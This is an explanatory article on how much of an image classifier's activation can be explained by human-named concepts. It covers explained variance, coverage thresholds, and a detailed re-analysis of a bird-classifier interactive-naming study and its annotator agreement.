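# Measuring how much of a neural network's activation is explained by human-named concepts

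## What it means for a named concept to explain an activation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "fire truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on example pictures. The intermediate numbers that a network computes have no labels, and concept-based explanation is the attempt to label them. A researcher looks at which pictures, and which parts of them, make a given number large, and attaches a name such as "wing" or "beak" if those pictures have something recognisable in common. Usually this works for some of the numbers and fails for others. The measured share of numbers with names depends a good deal on what the researcher decides to count.

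### From an image to a class score

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes a new grid from the previous one. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous grid, and each filter produces its own grid of responses, called a channel. The last few grids are coarse but have many channels. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. Its last grid has 7 × 7 positions with 768 channels at each, so one photograph becomes 49 lists of 768 numbers, or 37,632 values.

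A *unit* is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer, whose output a researcher can read for any image. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) treats a unit as the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept. An *activation* is the value that a unit, or a whole layer taken as a vector, produces for an image or for one place in it. An activation can therefore be a single number or a list of 768 numbers, which is one source of confusion when people compare percentages.

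After the last grid, the arithmetic in many classifiers is short enough to write out. The network averages each channel over all its places, which leaves one number per unit, and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, gave what is still the standard formula. If F₁ is the pooled activation of unit 1 and w₁ is the weight that links unit 1 to the class, then

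class score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

plus, in many networks, a constant that is the same for every image. Each class has its own weights, so one set of activations yields a score for every class. A last function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest one is the prediction. (Many papers call the class score a logit.)

Because the score is a sum, each unit's *contribution* to it is the unit's weight times its activation. A positive contribution is evidence for the class, and a negative one is evidence against it. Contributions are harder to assign earlier in the network, because nonlinear steps lie between the activation and the score. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) compares three common rules for assigning them. When the last step and the way of combining concepts are both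 linear, the three rules agree and their contributions add up exactly to the score. Otherwise, the rules can disagree and the total can differ from the score.

Averaging over places is also a sum, so Zhou and colleagues could reverse the order of the two steps and calculate how much each place in the image contributed. The result is a heatmap over the image, bright on the animal's head for "hen" and on the plates for "barbell". A heatmap that shows where in the image an activation comes from is called an *activation map*. Theirs combines all the units for one class, but researchers can also draw one for a single unit. An activation map shows where an activation comes from but not what it means. A bright patch at the edge of a wing could come from the wing's outline, the texture of the feathers or the sky behind.

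### Naming an activation and rebuilding it

A *concept* is a group of activations or image regions that a person recognises as one kind of thing and can name. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a looser mathematical definition, a vector that represents the activations that relevant images produce. An algorithm can find such a vector without anyone recognising what it represents, so a vector can meet this definition without meeting the first.

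Saying that "beak" explains part of a hummingbird score involves two claims. The first is that the name fits the activation, meaning that when the activation is high, the picture contains a beak and the activation map overlaps it. The second is that the activation contributes to the score. Either claim can be true without the other, because a unit that fits its name perfectly may have almost no weight for the class, and the unit that contributes most to the score may respond to something nobody can identify.

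Some methods skip single units and break up the whole activation vector into components, which they add back together. The sum is a *reconstruction* of the original vector. The usual measure of its quality is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over all the examples. For example, if a single unit has activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four images, the average is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 20. A reconstruction of 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors that add up to 2, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0.

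Explained variance can be negative, which means the reconstruction is worse than guessing the average activation. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a short list of components. The autoencoder left 0.22 of the variance unexplained on the original image model. After they retrained that model for a new task, the same components left 1.28 unexplained, so the explained variance was −0.28.

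A high value does not show that a person can name the components, because the formula does not measure this. Sharma's autoencoder reached 0.9978 on the aircraft classifier, yet one of its components responds mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the engine region. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

Variance explained can overstate even how good the reconstruction is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report a language model case in which the reconstruction explained 99.96% of the variance. One direction in the activations held nearly all of that variance, and the autoencoder reproduced it almost exactly, but 33% of the variance in the other directions remained unexplained. Their evidence is from text models, and the problem may well be milder in image classifiers, but the formula weights large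 variation heavily in both.

Explained variance also doesn't track the class score closely. In tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Kůr and colleagues found that reconstruction errors at the layer just before the last step caused only about a quarter of the class-score error that errors of their size could have caused. Most of what the reconstructions missed lay in directions to which the class weights were insensitive. A missing piece with little variance but a large weight could therefore change the class score more than explained variance would suggest.

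### Coverage is a fraction with three choices in it

*Coverage* is the share of the activations under study that has a concept name. Computing it requires first defining the numerator and denominator.

How much a set of named concepts explains depends on what counts as one activation. Sharma's classifier has 768 units. For each photograph, it produces 37,632 values before pooling and 768 pooled activations. Naming ten units covers only 1.3% of the units, but it covers most of the contributions if those ten drive most of the scores. Other studies count whole images, and treat an image as explained only if enough of its activations have names.

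Naming all 768 activations for every photograph would take too much work, and most of them hardly affect the outcome. Researchers therefore try to explain only the activations strong enough to pass a *significance threshold*. A significant activation without a concept is called an *unnamed activation*. The denominator of coverage includes all significant activations and excludes weaker ones, whether or not they have a name.

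The numerator depends on a *match threshold*, the rule that decides when a name fits well enough to count. One of Sharma's components responds mostly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism, and more weakly to various parts of the fuselage. A lenient judge would name it "flap track fairing", while a strict one would leave it unnamed. When people do the naming, the threshold may be just their own sense of whether a group of pictures belongs together. Automatic methods need an explicit rule, such as a minimum overlap between the region where a unit is active and the region that people have labelled as the concept.

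### The same two names, three different coverages

Suppose five units make positive contributions of 5.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to a class score, for a total of 10.0. A person who studies the activation maps can name only the first two. The significant set is the smallest set of contributions that reaches a chosen share of the total. At 80%, it contains the first two units, and both have names. At 90%, it also needs the third, which raises the sum from 8.0 to 9.2. At 95%, it needs the fourth as well.

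| Share of the positive score required | Significant contributions | Coverage by count | Coverage by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0, 3.0 | 2 of 2, or 100% | 8.0 of 8.0, or 100% |
| 90% | 5.0, 3.0, 1.2 | 2 of 3, or 67% | 8.0 of 9.2, or 87% |
| 95% | 5.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 2 of 4, or 50% | 8.0 of 9.7, or 82% |

The names and the classifier are the same under all three rules, and each rule is defensible. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) applied the 90% rule to a bird classifier in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*.

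Coverage by count falls faster because each small contribution counts as much as a large one. Coverage by weight cannot drop below 80% in this example, even when the set includes all five contributions. The gap can be much wider in a real layer. If the last 2.0 of the score came from 2,000 tiny contributions instead of three, the two names would cover 0.1% of the contributions by count but still 80% by weight.

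A stricter significance threshold can also lower measured coverage. If the person could name the 3.0 and the 1.2 but not the 5.0, coverage by count would be 67% under the 90% rule and 50% under the stricter 80% rule. The direction of the change depends on whether the strongest activations are also the easiest to name, which has to be checked.

Coverage also depends on the match threshold, so a coverage figure is nearly impossible to interpret without both thresholds. With the significant set fixed at the 90% version, suppose the name for the 5.0 contribution fits 95 of the 100 images that activate its unit most, and the name for the 3.0 contribution fits 70 of 100. A match threshold of 60 accepts both names and leaves coverage at 67% by count. A threshold of 80 rejects the second name, and coverage drops to 33% by count and 54% by weight.

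If other units contributed −4.0, the class score would be 6.0, and the two named contributions would add up to more than the whole score. The rule in the example therefore counts only the positive contributions. "90% of the score" is shorthand for 90% of the evidence in favour of the class, and by design the rule does not explain the evidence against it.

Published studies differ on all of these choices. One counts heatmaps that people sorted by hand, another counts the units in a layer, and others measure a share of a neuron's effect or of the variance in a layer. Their percentages therefore cannot be ranked against each other, and a study that reports 80% may have explained less of its network than one that reports 40%.

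### What an unnamed share can conceal

Coverage matters in practice because a classifier can reach the right answer from the wrong part of the picture. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) split each class score into a constant and a sum of contributions from 2,048 components, much as in the formula above. For "hummingbird", one component responded to bird feeders. About 15% of the training pictures for that class showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. The researchers then collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four different classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". An explanation that named "beak" and "wing" but left out the feeder components would accurately describe part of the score without revealing the reliance on feeders.

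The feeder was one of 322 such features that Neuhaus and colleagues found across 233 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A person inspected only ten selected components per class, so the true number could be higher.

Newer models also use the background to classify objects. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible background and tested whether classifiers could identify the missing object. Six representative models were right 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of that accuracy could come from traces left by the filling-in. But the reverse test also suggests that the models use the background, because accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when the objects appeared on plain backgrounds.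 Most of the evidence still came from the object, so a list of object parts could look like a good explanation even though a real share of the score came from outside the object.

Yeh and colleagues argue more generally that several named concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is still undiscovered. They propose a completeness score, which measures how well the classifier's output can be recovered from concept scores alone. Coverage is a cruder check, but it at least keeps track of the unnamed activations so that people can inspect them. Some will be harmless or too rare to form a group. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues found others on the edge of the image or on background with no clear meaning, which they regarded as possible warning signs about the classifier.

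## Bird classifier study: how many significant activations people could name

The 90% rule comes from a study in which people did all the naming. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues gave five annotators 1,502 activation maps from a bird species classifier, and the annotators sorted the maps into groups and named the groups. For most species, they left roughly 20 to 40% of the maps unnamed. Nearly every image had at least one named activation, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the images had every significant activation named.

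The maps did not come directly from the classifier's units, and the annotators saw only part of the evidence behind each class score. The meaning of the percentages therefore depends on the steps between the photograph and the map.

### The photographs and the classifier

The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the pictures through Flickr's image search and had several online workers check each one (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). Workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts and recorded 312 visual attributes, such as the colour of the belly. Some species look nearly identical even to expert bird watchers. All 200 have the same basic parts, so finding a wing or a beak does not identify the species. A useful concept here is often a part with a particular look, such as a red crown.

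In 2011, Wah and colleagues classified 17.3% of the pictures correctly with a method that received the true positions of the parts. The neural network that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues studied, choosing among all 200 species, correctly classified 583 of the 691 pictures in the study, or 84%. Some of that accuracy could come from earlier training on the same pictures. On the dataset's web page, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, its creators warn that the pictures overlap with ImageNet, so the training data of a network first trained on ImageNet may include some of the test pictures.

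### Five X-features in place of 4,096 features

One of the classifier's last layers has 4,096 features. Even if only a few per cent of them mattered for a given picture, an annotator would have to examine a hundred or more maps. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues therefore attached a second, smaller network to that layer. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) had introduced this *explanation network* to copy the score for a single class. It passes the 4,096 values through layers of 800 and 100 units to five final units, called *X-features*, whose weighted sum reproduces the class score. Each species has its own explanation network, so the Mallard's X-features have no counterparts in the Green Jay's network.

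Qi and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, using Lasso, a standard selection method, to pick the few existing features that matter most, but it worked badly. On 30 species, Lasso selected 232 features on average, and its estimate of the class score (usually between 0 and 50) was still off by about 1.0 on new pictures. With five X-features, the average error was 0.17 across all 200 species. The evidence for a species seems to be spread across many of the 4,096 features, and the explanation network has to recombine them.

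Training minimises a sum of three main terms, plus a routine penalty on large weights:

loss = mean of (v·E − ŷ)² + β × mean of log(1 + qQₖ) + η × mean of cos²(Eₗ, Eₘ)

The first term measures *faithfulness* as the average squared error of the copy. E is the list of five X-feature values for a picture, v is the list of their weights, and ŷ is the original network's class score. On its own, this term has a useless solution in which one X-feature equals the class score, making the copy perfect but explaining nothing.

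The second term, *sparse reconstruction*, prevents this. An extra piece of network is trained to rebuild the 4,096 original features from the five X-features, and Qₖ is its average squared error on feature k. To rebuild many features, the X-features have to carry more varied information than a single score. But rebuilding all 4,096 would fill them with information unrelated to the species. The logarithm addresses this by making the penalty grow slowly for large errors. With q set to 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an error of 1 and only 4.6 for an error of 100, so training can leave some features poorly rebuilt and concentrate on others.

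The third term rewards *orthogonality*, which here means that the X-features do not duplicate one another. For each pair of X-features, Eₗ and Eₘ are the lists of their values over the training pictures. The squared cosine between the lists is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. The constants β and η weight the second and third terms.

The two papers describe sparsity slightly differently. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues describe it as having few X-features active in each picture, whereas Qi and colleagues' sparsity term limits how many of the 4,096 features the network rebuilds. The formula does not directly penalise having all five X-features active in a picture. The study's counts of significant activations are low partly because five is the maximum. Qi and colleagues chose five because adding more did not improve the copy and produced X-features with zero weight.

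When Qi and colleagues replaced the original score with the copied one, the predicted class stayed the same for 99.99% of test pictures. In the naming study, the two networks had identical accuracy on 11 of the 12 species. On the Green Jay, accuracy rose from 94.7% to 96.5%, a difference of one picture out of 57. The typical error in the copied scores was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the species.

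Qi and colleagues trained each explanation network on 50 pictures of its species and 8,000 of other birds. Most species in the collection have 60 pictures, including eight of the 12 in the naming study. The "test set" that people annotated therefore probably contained every available picture of each species, including many that the explanation network had trained on.

The study also measures coverage only of the X-features, and matching scores do not show that the original classifier works through the same five quantities. Qi and colleagues partially checked this using heatmaps of the X-features for 30 species. They kept only the parts of each picture where a heatmap reached at least 5% of its peak, filled in the rest artificially and ran the original classifier. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 88% on the full pictures. When they kept only the parts above 30% of the peak, accuracy fell to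 41%. The faint parts of the heatmaps evidently matter, although people tend to choose names based on the bright parts.

### Which activations count, and how they become maps

The class score is now a sum of at most five contributions, one from each X-feature. The study uses the 90% rule from the earlier example with five contributions as its significance threshold.

In one example from Qi and colleagues, an X-feature for a European goldfinch's golden feathers contributed 63.1 and one for its red forehead contributed 15.2. If these were the only positive contributions, the feathers would make up 81% of the total. The forehead would then be significant under a 90% rule but not under an 80% rule.

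The rule left 1,502 significant activations in 691 pictures, an average of 2.17 per picture.

| Species | Images | Significant activations | Average per image | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laysan Albatross | 60 | 118 | 1.97 | 52 |
| Crested Auklet | 44 | 108 | 2.45 | 41 |
| Brewer Blackbird | 59 | 158 | 2.68 | 40 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | 60 | 120 | 2.00 | 57 |
| Northern Fulmar | 60 | 73 | 1.22 | 53 |
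| Green Jay | 57 | 167 | 2.93 | 54 |
| Mallard | 60 | 138 | 2.30 | 53 |
| Black Tern | 60 | 125 | 2.08 | 45 |
| Common Tern | 60 | 170 | 2.83 | 39 |
| Elegant Tern | 60 | 124 | 2.07 | 45 |
| Green-tailed Towhee | 60 | 120 | 2.00 | 55 |
| Black-capped Vireo | 51 | 81 | 1.59 | 49 |
| All | 691 | 1,502 | 2.17 | 583 |

The averages here follow from the published counts, and the last column follows from the published accuracies of the original network. (For the vireo, the paper prints an average of 1.49, but 81 divided by 51 is 1.59.)

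An X-feature value is a single number, which is not enough for a person to name a concept. The researchers therefore turned each value into a heatmap with excitation backpropagation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The method starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen unit and passes it down through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight.

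Suppose a unit has a probability of 0.6 and three inputs with activations of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 1 and −1. Activation times weight is 1 for each of the first two inputs, and the third is ignored because its weight is negative. The first two inputs therefore split the 0.6 equally, receiving 0.3 each. At a chosen convolutional layer, the method sums the probabilities of all the channels at each position to produce the map.

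Zhang and colleagues also proposed a contrastive version, which subtracts the map of a hypothetical unit whose weights have the opposite sign and keeps only what remains above zero. In a picture with an elephant and a zebra, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, and the contrastive map picked out the elephant better. Qi and colleagues used the contrastive version for X-features and scaled each map separately, so brightness shows how an X-feature's activation is spread over the picture, and a weak X-feature can look as bright as a strong one.

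*When Explanations Lie* (2019) later cast doubt on this family of maps. It analysed methods that pass a modified relevance score down through the network instead of the ordinary gradient. When the layers' matrices contain only non-negative numbers, the product of many layers tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which produces the same pattern whatever class the calculation starts from. All but one of the methods analysed converged this way on two standard networks, and many of the resulting maps highlighted low-level image features.

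Excitation backpropagation also uses only positive weights. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University group behind the bird study, concedes that the method was "not always reliable". It cites findings that such maps tend to highlight conspicuous areas such as strong edges, whether or not the classification depends on them. A bird's eye is a small, high-contrast spot, and "eye" was a common name in the study, so some of the maps given that name may reflect the mapping method more than the classifier. The same could be true of some maps that nobody could name, so it is hard to tell whether better maps would have raised or lowered coverage.

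### Grouping, naming, discarding and leaving

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call their procedure *interactive naming*. The annotator opens one species at a time and sees the significant maps from all its pictures together, under the heading "Unlabeled Examples". There is no fixed list of concepts. The annotator drags maps into groups, adds names, and can later move maps between groups or merge groups. According to the workshop version of the paper, the annotator can also discard maps that look like noise or leave them where they are. The annotator does not have to identify the species.

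The design draws on a problem that Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) described in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. People's idea of a category shifts while they are labelling, so their early labels can conflict with their late ones. In five experiments, the researchers found that letting people group items made the labels more consistent. The problem is acute for bird maps because a bright blotch on one bird may mean nothing to a person until they see ten similar ones next to it.

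The interface also mixed together the maps from different X-features, which was sensible because one X-feature can respond to two unrelated things. Qi and colleagues found one that responded to the red spot on the heads of male downy woodpeckers and to stripes on the heads and bodies of females, which lack the spot. According to the 2021 retrospective, such mergers appeared in many of the group's experiments, and the training objective cannot prevent them. If half the pictures of a species show one cue and half show another, a single X-feature that responds to either cue predicts the class perfectly without redundancy. The retrospective presents interactive naming as one response, because a person can see that the red spot and the stripes belong in separate groups.

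In the coverage counts, a map is "named" if it belongs to a group. Verbal labels were optional, so a group without one could still count. Every significant map outside a group counted as unnamed, whether the annotator had discarded it or never touched it.

Annotators mostly used their own judgement to set the match threshold, but the researchers told them not to create concepts that fitted only one or two images. Some did so anyway, and the researchers removed the few groups with fewer than three images before calculating the results. In a species with 60 pictures, a cue therefore had to appear in at least 5% of them to count as named.

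### How much received a name

In most species, roughly 20 to 40% of the significant activations had no name, so coverage by count was about 60 to 80%. If that range held for all 12 species, between 300 and 600 of the 1,502 activations were unnamed. The share that at least one of the five annotators named was not much higher than the share a typical annotator named alone, because they mostly skipped the same activations.

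Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also calculated coverage by picture. A picture is *partially covered* if at least one of its significant activations has a name, and *completely covered* if all of them do. For most annotators, partial coverage was high in nearly every species, while complete coverage was under 50%. Depending on the measure, the same study can be used to claim that people could explain most of the pictures or fewer than half.

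The paper presents these results mainly as bar charts, but for one annotator and four species it also lists how often each combination of names occurred, as a percentage. We can examine these results more closely by converting the percentages back into numbers of pictures.

| Species | Images | Images with no name | Names given, counting each once per image | Significant activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
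| Laysan Albatross | 60 | 6 | 95 | 118 |
| Crested Auklet | 44 | 2 | 59 | 108 |
| Green Jay | 57 | 5 | 93 | 167 |
| Black-capped Vireo | 51 | 1 | 51 | 81 |
| Total | 212 | 14 | 298 | 474 |

This annotator gave at least one name to 198 of the 212 pictures, a partial coverage of 93%. They named at least 298 of the 474 activations, or 63%. The true figure could be higher, because two maps in one picture that both went into the "eye" group appear only once in the list.

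The lists also omit unnamed activations, which makes them easy to overlook. For the vireo, the explanation was "eye" alone in 45 of the 51 pictures. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues took this to mean that the network used only the eye area in those pictures, and suggested that a practitioner might ask whether the eye is distinctive enough. But the vireo had 81 significant activations, and the list accounts for only 51. The other 30 were either second maps in the same group or maps with no name, and the list does not show which. If the vireo was like most species in the study, between 16 and 32 of its activations were unnamed. A more accurate explanation for many of these pictures may therefore be the eye plus something nobody could name.

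### Why complete coverage falls so far below partial coverage

Some of the gap between complete and partial coverage arises because a picture with three significant activations needs three names to be completely covered and only one to be partially covered. If annotators named 70% of activations, each independently of the others, about 34% of such pictures would be completely covered and about 97% would be at least partially covered.

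| Significant activations in the image | Completely covered | Partially covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.7² = 49% | 1 − 0.3² = 91% |
| 3 | 0.7³ = 34% | 1 − 0.3³ = 97% |

Complete coverage depends on the number of activations per picture, even when the annotators' skill is constant. Suppose the annotators name the same share of activations for the Northern Fulmar and the Green Jay. The fulmar had 73 activations in 60 pictures. If 47 pictures had one activation and 13 had two, complete coverage would be about 65%. The jay had 167 activations in 57 pictures. If 53 pictures had three and four had two, complete coverage would be about 35%. Someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that jays are much harder to explain than fulmars.

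However, annotators do not name activations independently. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues report that one significant activation dominates most decisions and that the others often seem too weak to produce a recognisable concept. Suppose annotators name the strongest activation 95% of the time and the second one 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but for a picture with two activations, complete coverage drops from 49% to 43% and partial coverage rises from 91% to 97%. Both changes are in the same direction as the published pattern.

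The vireo list supports the same conclusion. With 81 activations in 51 pictures, at least 21 pictures must have had exactly one. If each activation had an independent 70% chance of being named, about six of those 21 pictures would have no named activation. Only one vireo picture had none, so unless this annotator named far more than 70% of the vireo activations, a picture's only or leading activation was unusually easy to name.

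Other effects work in the opposite direction. Some photographs are probably difficult throughout, for instance because of an odd pose or clutter, so annotators can't name any of their maps. In the extreme case, if annotators could name everything in 70% of photographs and nothing in the rest, complete and partial coverage would both be 70%. Naming by groups also links photographs, because when a third similar map completes a new group, all three maps get a name at once.

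In every picture with two or more significant activations, the strongest supplied less than 90% of the positive score, because an activation that reached 90% by itself would have been the only significant one. The others together supplied more than 10%, which is not negligible. Coverage by weight would probably still be higher than the 60 to 80% by count, because the unnamed activations were often the weaker ones, but the paper does not report coverage by weight.

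### Why some maps stayed unnamed

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues looked through the unnamed maps and found two reasons, besides weakness, why they had not been named. Many looked like noise, such as those already mentioned on image edges and unclear background. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group.

A rare but sensible cue needs more pictures, as the researchers suggest, and its absence from the named set is weak evidence about the classifier. With about 60 pictures per species, something that appears in one bird out of 40 would usually show up in fewer than three maps, however obvious it was. A bright patch at the edge of a picture could be a defect of the heatmap, or it could mean that the classifier uses something it shouldn't. More pictures of the same kind might produce enough similar patches to form a group without explaining why they matter.

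The paper does not count how many of the unnamed activations, 20 to 40% of the significant ones, belong to each kind, so its figures don't show which kind was more common. If most were rare cues, a larger collection could bring coverage close to complete. If most fell on edges and background, the explanation network or the classifier would need improvement.

Some of the failures also depend on what an annotator accepts as a concept. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) sorts the features of newer image models into categories that include "background", for features that cover everything except the main object, and "positional", for features that respond to a fixed place in the image whatever the image shows. Under that scheme, an annotator could name a group of maps that all light up the left edge. An annotator looking for parts of a bird would probably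 treat the group as noise and report lower coverage for the same classifier.

### What the 90% rule left out

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used one significance threshold throughout, so their results do not show how much coverage depends on it. Their remark about weak secondary activations suggests that a looser rule of 80% would have removed some of the activations people found hardest to name, and so would probably have raised complete coverage. A rule of 95% would have included more weak activations.

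The explanation network limits the number of activations that could need a name. If every X-feature in every picture had counted as significant, there would have been 3,455 activations instead of 1,502. Counting the original layer's features in the same way would give about 2.8 million. Most of the reduction therefore came from choosing five X-features per species, before the 90% rule was applied.

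Annotators never saw maps for X-features with negative weights, though these features may matter most for species that resemble one another. The study included three tern species, and the classifier recognised only 39 of the 60 Common Terns. If it distinguishes terns partly by cues that lower the "Common Tern" score, the annotators had no chance to name those cues.

The maps also show evidence for the correct species, even in the 108 pictures the original classifier got wrong. For the 21 misclassified Common Terns, a full set of names would explain why the "Common Tern" score was so high, but not why another species scored higher.

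### Later work with people

The same five researchers used the method again in a larger study, *User-Guided Global Explanations for Deep Image Recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021). Participants used an interactive-naming interface on two visual recognition tasks. The aim was to produce a *global explanation*, a list of the reasons behind a network's decisions across a whole test set and how often each occurs. A reason is a small set of named concepts, such as "eye" and "closed wing", which one annotator of the bird maps found together in 57% of Laysan Albatross pictures.

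Participants explained the data with a small number of concepts, and their concepts agreed to a significant extent. This sounds more favourable than the 2018 result, but the abstract includes no percentage of unnamed activations to compare with the earlier 20 to 40%. A small set of concepts can also be enough to summarise common reasons while many individual activations remain unnamed.

Maps can be useful even without names. The 2021 retrospective describes a test in which non-experts learned to tell apart five similar-looking kinds of gull. Seeing the explanation network's maps raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. In a similar test with four categories of breast cancer cells, the maps made no difference, because people soon did almost as well as the network without them. Neither test involved interactive naming, but the gull result suggests that an activation outside the named set can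 still represent something people can learn.

More recent user studies tend to give people a narrower task. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users answered questions about concepts that a model had discovered. In one task, they typed one or two words for a set of images that the researchers had already grouped. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) supplies the name as well. In one of its two surveys, participants saw 20 groups of three images with heatmaps, each under the name of an object, and judged whether each heatmap marked a real part of that object, such as a car's tyre or windscreen. Agreeing that a bright patch lies on a car is easier than deciding unprompted what a patch has in common with 60 others, so a high approval rate in such a survey would not mean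 that people could have named the same share of activations themselves.

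## Whether different people and algorithms group activations into the same concepts

If two annotators each name 70% of a classifier's significant activations but choose different ones, the 70% reflects the annotators more than the classifier. All five annotators in the bird study worked through the same 1,502 maps, so their choices can be compared. They mostly agreed on which activations to name, but agreed less on where one concept ends and the next begins, and much less on what to call each concept.

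### Which activations received names

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues counted how many of the five annotators had named each activation. The most common count was five, and the second most common was zero. If each annotator had independently named a random 70% of the activations, the most common count would have been four, and only about four of the 1,502 activations would have had no name at all.

The researchers compared pairs of annotators using the *Jaccard index*, the number of activations that both people named divided by the number that at least one of them named. The mean was 0.79, with species averages from 0.70 for the Black Tern to 0.86 for the Green Jay. Two people who each named a random 70% of activations would score 0.54. If they each name 70% and score 0.79, both name about 62% of the activations, only one names 16%, and neither names 22%. Swapping one annotator for the other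 would then change whether about one activation in six counts as named, though total coverage might barely change because some activations would gain a name and others would lose one.

Coverage of these maps therefore did not depend mainly on individual preference. But all five people saw the same heatmaps and were told to avoid tiny groups, so a gap they share could come from the mapping method or the procedure as well as from the classifier.

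### Matching one person's groups to another's

Two annotators can group the same activations under different names, so the study first compared which activations were in each group. For each pair of annotators, it counted how many activations each of one annotator's groups shared with each of the other's. A *one-to-one matching* pairs up the groups, using each at most once, so that the pairs share as many activations as possible. A *one-to-many matching* also allows one broad group to match several narrower ones. In the paper's example, one annotator's "open wing" and "body" both match a second annotator's "wing", and the first annotator's "eye" matches the second's "head", "eye" and "head and wing".

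Suppose two annotators have both named the same 100 activations, with these overlaps:

| First annotator | Second annotator: "wing" | "eye" | "head" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "open wing" | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| "body" | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| "eye" | 3 | 35 | 12 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs "open wing" with "wing", "eye" with "eye" and "body" with "head", which gives 30 + 35 + 2 = 67% agreement. If "wing" can match both "open wing" and "body", and the first annotator's "eye" can match both "eye" and "head", agreement rises to 95%. The other five activations are in groups that still do not match.

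In the study, mean agreement was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 with one-to-many matching, so much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the maps. These figures exclude activations that only one of the two people named. On average, both people named 79 of every 100 activations that at least one of them named. Multiplying that share by the one-to-one agreement gives a rough estimate that about 62 of the 100 were in groups that matched one-to-one.

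| Species | One-to-one agreement | One-to-many agreement | Same name, by one-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged Blackbird | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Black-capped Vireo | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Crested Auklet | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Green Jay | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Green-tailed Towhee | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Common Tern | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

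The study does not correct these scores for chance, which matters when one group is very large. In the vireo list discussed earlier, 46 of the 51 names were "eye". Two people who sorted maps at random in those proportions would agree on about 82% of them, so the vireo's 0.86 is weak evidence of a shared concept. The same annotator's names for the Crested Auklet were spread over "wing", "beak", "crown", "neck" and "feet", so random sorting would produce only about 28% agreement. The auklet's 0.82 is therefore much stronger evidence, even though the score is lower.

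### Agreement on words

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then checked whether matched groups had compatible names, giving more weight to pairs that shared more activations. Names were equivalent for 57% of the weight in the one-to-one matching, under a somewhat loose standard that accepted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. When one name only had to cover part of the other, as "wing" covers part of "wing and eye", the figure rose to 98%.

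The looser test is very easy to pass, since an annotator who called everything "wing and eye" would be compatible with anyone who used either word. Some names still failed, either because they meant different things ("tail" and "wing") or because they were too vague to compare ("multiple parts captured"). The paper concludes that the exact meanings of the labels "should not be trusted" across annotators. Continuing the rough calculation, only about 35 of the 100 activations that at least one person named would be in matched groups with equivalent names. A coverage figure of 70% can therefore be fairly repeatable even if the explanation behind it changes with the annotator.

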